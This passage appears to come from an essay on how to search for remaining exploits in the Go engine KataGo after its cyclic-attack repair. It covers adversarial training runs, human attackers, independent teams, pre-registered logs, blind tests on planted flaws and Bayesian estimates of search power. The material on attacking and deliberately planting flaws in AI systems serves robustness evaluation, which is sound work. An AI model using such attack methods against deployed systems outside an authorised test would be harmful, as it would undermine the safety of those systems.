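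A team could reduce the compute needed by filling the archive with adversaries that beat the victim at very few visits and then training the most unusual ones further. This would miss any exploit that only a long training run can find, so it should supplement victim-play rather than replace it.

### Could people have found the cyclic attack?

People can also search for weaknesses, though readers in the 2023 discussion disagreed about how good they are at it. One thought that human players could have found the cyclic attack without a program. This reader expected that a group of people would suggest, among their first thousand ideas, that an engine might miscount the liberties of a circular group. If each idea took a week to test, a hundred good players could try all thousand in ten weeks. The total would be about 19 years of work, well within the wager's 50 researcher-years. The reader mainly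 worried that discouraged players might miss the idea that worked.

Another reader doubted it because strong open-source engines had been available for about six years, many players were interested in tactics against them, and nobody had found the attack. This reader also argued that people tend to find the same bugs as each other, while automated searches find different ones. Fuzzers regularly find faults in software that people have reviewed for decades, and a slightly modified one had just found a flaw in widely used AMD processors.

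Overlap matters to anyone who relies on human searchers. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a fault. If ten reviewers are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is under 3 per cent. If they think so alike that either all of them notice it or none do, the chance stays at 70 per cent however many there are.

The six years without a report are weaker evidence, because nobody is known to have organised anything like the proposed search. There is also some evidence that people could have had the right idea. Wu recalls that engine developers already knew about errors on loops. Before the project began, one of Wang's co-workers had built a position that misled KataGo, and that position helped to inspire the project.

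But turning an idea into a working exploit can take many attempts. Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 to copy the continuous adversary's attack, even though he could study its games. A player who tests an unproven idea for a week might easily reject one that works. The estimate that loops would be among the first thousand ideas also came from somebody who already knew about the attack. A large organised effort might well have found the attack, but if it had failed, that would not have been strong evidence that no exploit existed.

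People are more clearly useful after a program has found a weakness. An experienced Go player in the discussion observed that the adversary seemed to have memorised one victim's habits. Even after reaching a winning position, it often blundered several times in ways that this victim was unlikely to punish. Human attackers usually closed off the opponent's chances, and the player thought their methods would transfer better to other engines. If an old adversary stops winning after a repair, the team should therefore ask a person to try the same idea before concluding that the repair has worked.

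### Separate teams and a complete log

At least two teams should attack the frozen network without sharing adversaries or results until all have finished. If they find any exploits, the overlap between their findings would allow a capture–recapture estimate of how many exist. If they all used victim-play, they would probably miss the same exploits, so it would be better for one team to use quality-diversity search or human experts, even if that method is weaker on its own.

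Each team should register every run before it begins, with its starting point, training schedule and minimum length. The log should include runs that fail because of mistakes. In the first of the nine attack rounds, an error in copying files left old data in the training set for 122 of the run's 238 GPU-days. During the continuous adversary's training, a faulty estimate of its win rate raised the victim's visits too early.

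Runs like these use as much compute as any others but may have had less chance of success. The team should report the compute these runs used but exclude them when calculating the search's power. It also needs to decide in advance which errors disqualify a run, or it will be tempted to look for errors only in the runs that fail.

### Testing the search on a known flaw

To measure the search's power, the team runs the same search on an engine with a known exploit and records how often the search succeeds and how much compute it takes. KataGo networks from before the loop training are suitable targets. The last of them dates from December 2022, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it. The June 2022 network is more convenient because the amount of compute used in the original attack on it is known.

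This test has to be blind, so no run may start from a loop attack or from a snapshot chosen because it later led to one. The people choosing the settings should not know which network they are attacking. Even then the test will not be perfectly blind, because researchers have refined their training methods on loop attacks since 2022. A blind test on loops is hardly possible any more with human searchers, because every serious player who tries to beat an engine has heard of loop attacks.

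One published run from random weights found the cyclic attack, but one success in one attempt is not evidence of high power, especially since we know about the weakness only because that run succeeded. More generally, flaws that victim-play has already found are likely to be easier for it to find than those it has missed.

A separate group could avoid this bias by planting a flaw. It would train a network to misjudge some kind of position, check that a weak player could use the mistake to win, and give the searchers the network without describing the flaw. Planting several kinds of flaw would show which kinds the search method tends to miss.

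An invented example shows how the results would be used. A team carries out ten blind runs of 1,500 GPU-days each on a network with a known flaw, and six of them find it. It then carries out eight such runs on the repaired engine and finds nothing. Before the search, the team gave a 10 per cent chance that no exploit class remained. If each run would find a remaining exploit with probability q, and the runs are independent, then the probability that none remain is

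0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − q)^8)

| Power of one run (q) | Chance that all eight runs miss | Probability that none remain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07% | 99% |
| 26% | 9% | 55% |
| 5% | 66% | 14% |

The 60 per cent is the success rate on the known flaw, six in ten test runs, and 26 per cent is the lower end of the usual 95 per cent interval for that rate, so ten runs leave a great deal of uncertainty. Averaging over all possible values of q, starting from a flat prior, gives a 94 per cent probability that no flaws remain.

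The 5 per cent figure is for an exploit much harder to find than the known one. If the team thinks the next exploit is equally likely to be this hard to find or as easy as the known one, the eight fruitless runs raise the probability that none remain only to 25 per cent. Fifty fruitless runs would raise it to 74 per cent. Testing the search on the known flaw shows only how well it finds similar exploits, so the team still has to judge how different the next one might be.

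The 18 runs in the example would use 27,000 GPU-days, about twice the computation researchers have used so far to train adversaries against KataGo. With a hundred GPUs running constantly, the runs would take nine months.

### Who would pay for the search

Hardly anyone has a reason to spend that much. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, employed three of the five people on Tseng's team, and grants supported the other two. Academic interest can also fade quickly. When a member of Wang's team asked for full game records of the AlphaZero exploit, the people who found it seemed to have moved on to other projects.

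This makes public silence very weak evidence that no exploit remains. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone searches seriously without announcing it, and a 60 per cent chance that such a search would find and publish an exploit if one existed. Silence would then be 97 per cent likely even if the engine had another exploit. Someone who initially put the chance that no exploit remained at 10 per cent should raise it only to 10.3 per cent.

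A prize would encourage people to search, but mainly for easy exploits. If a run costs C and succeeds with probability q, the prize must exceed C/q for the search to pay for itself on average. For a run of 1,500 GPU-days with a 5 per cent chance of success, that is the price of 30,000 GPU-days. If the prize is smaller, people who search for the money will stop once only the harder exploits remain, and they have no reason to report their failures. A funder who wants to test a "last exploit" claim should therefore pay searchers for their time and compute, and require them to publish their logs whether or not they find anything.
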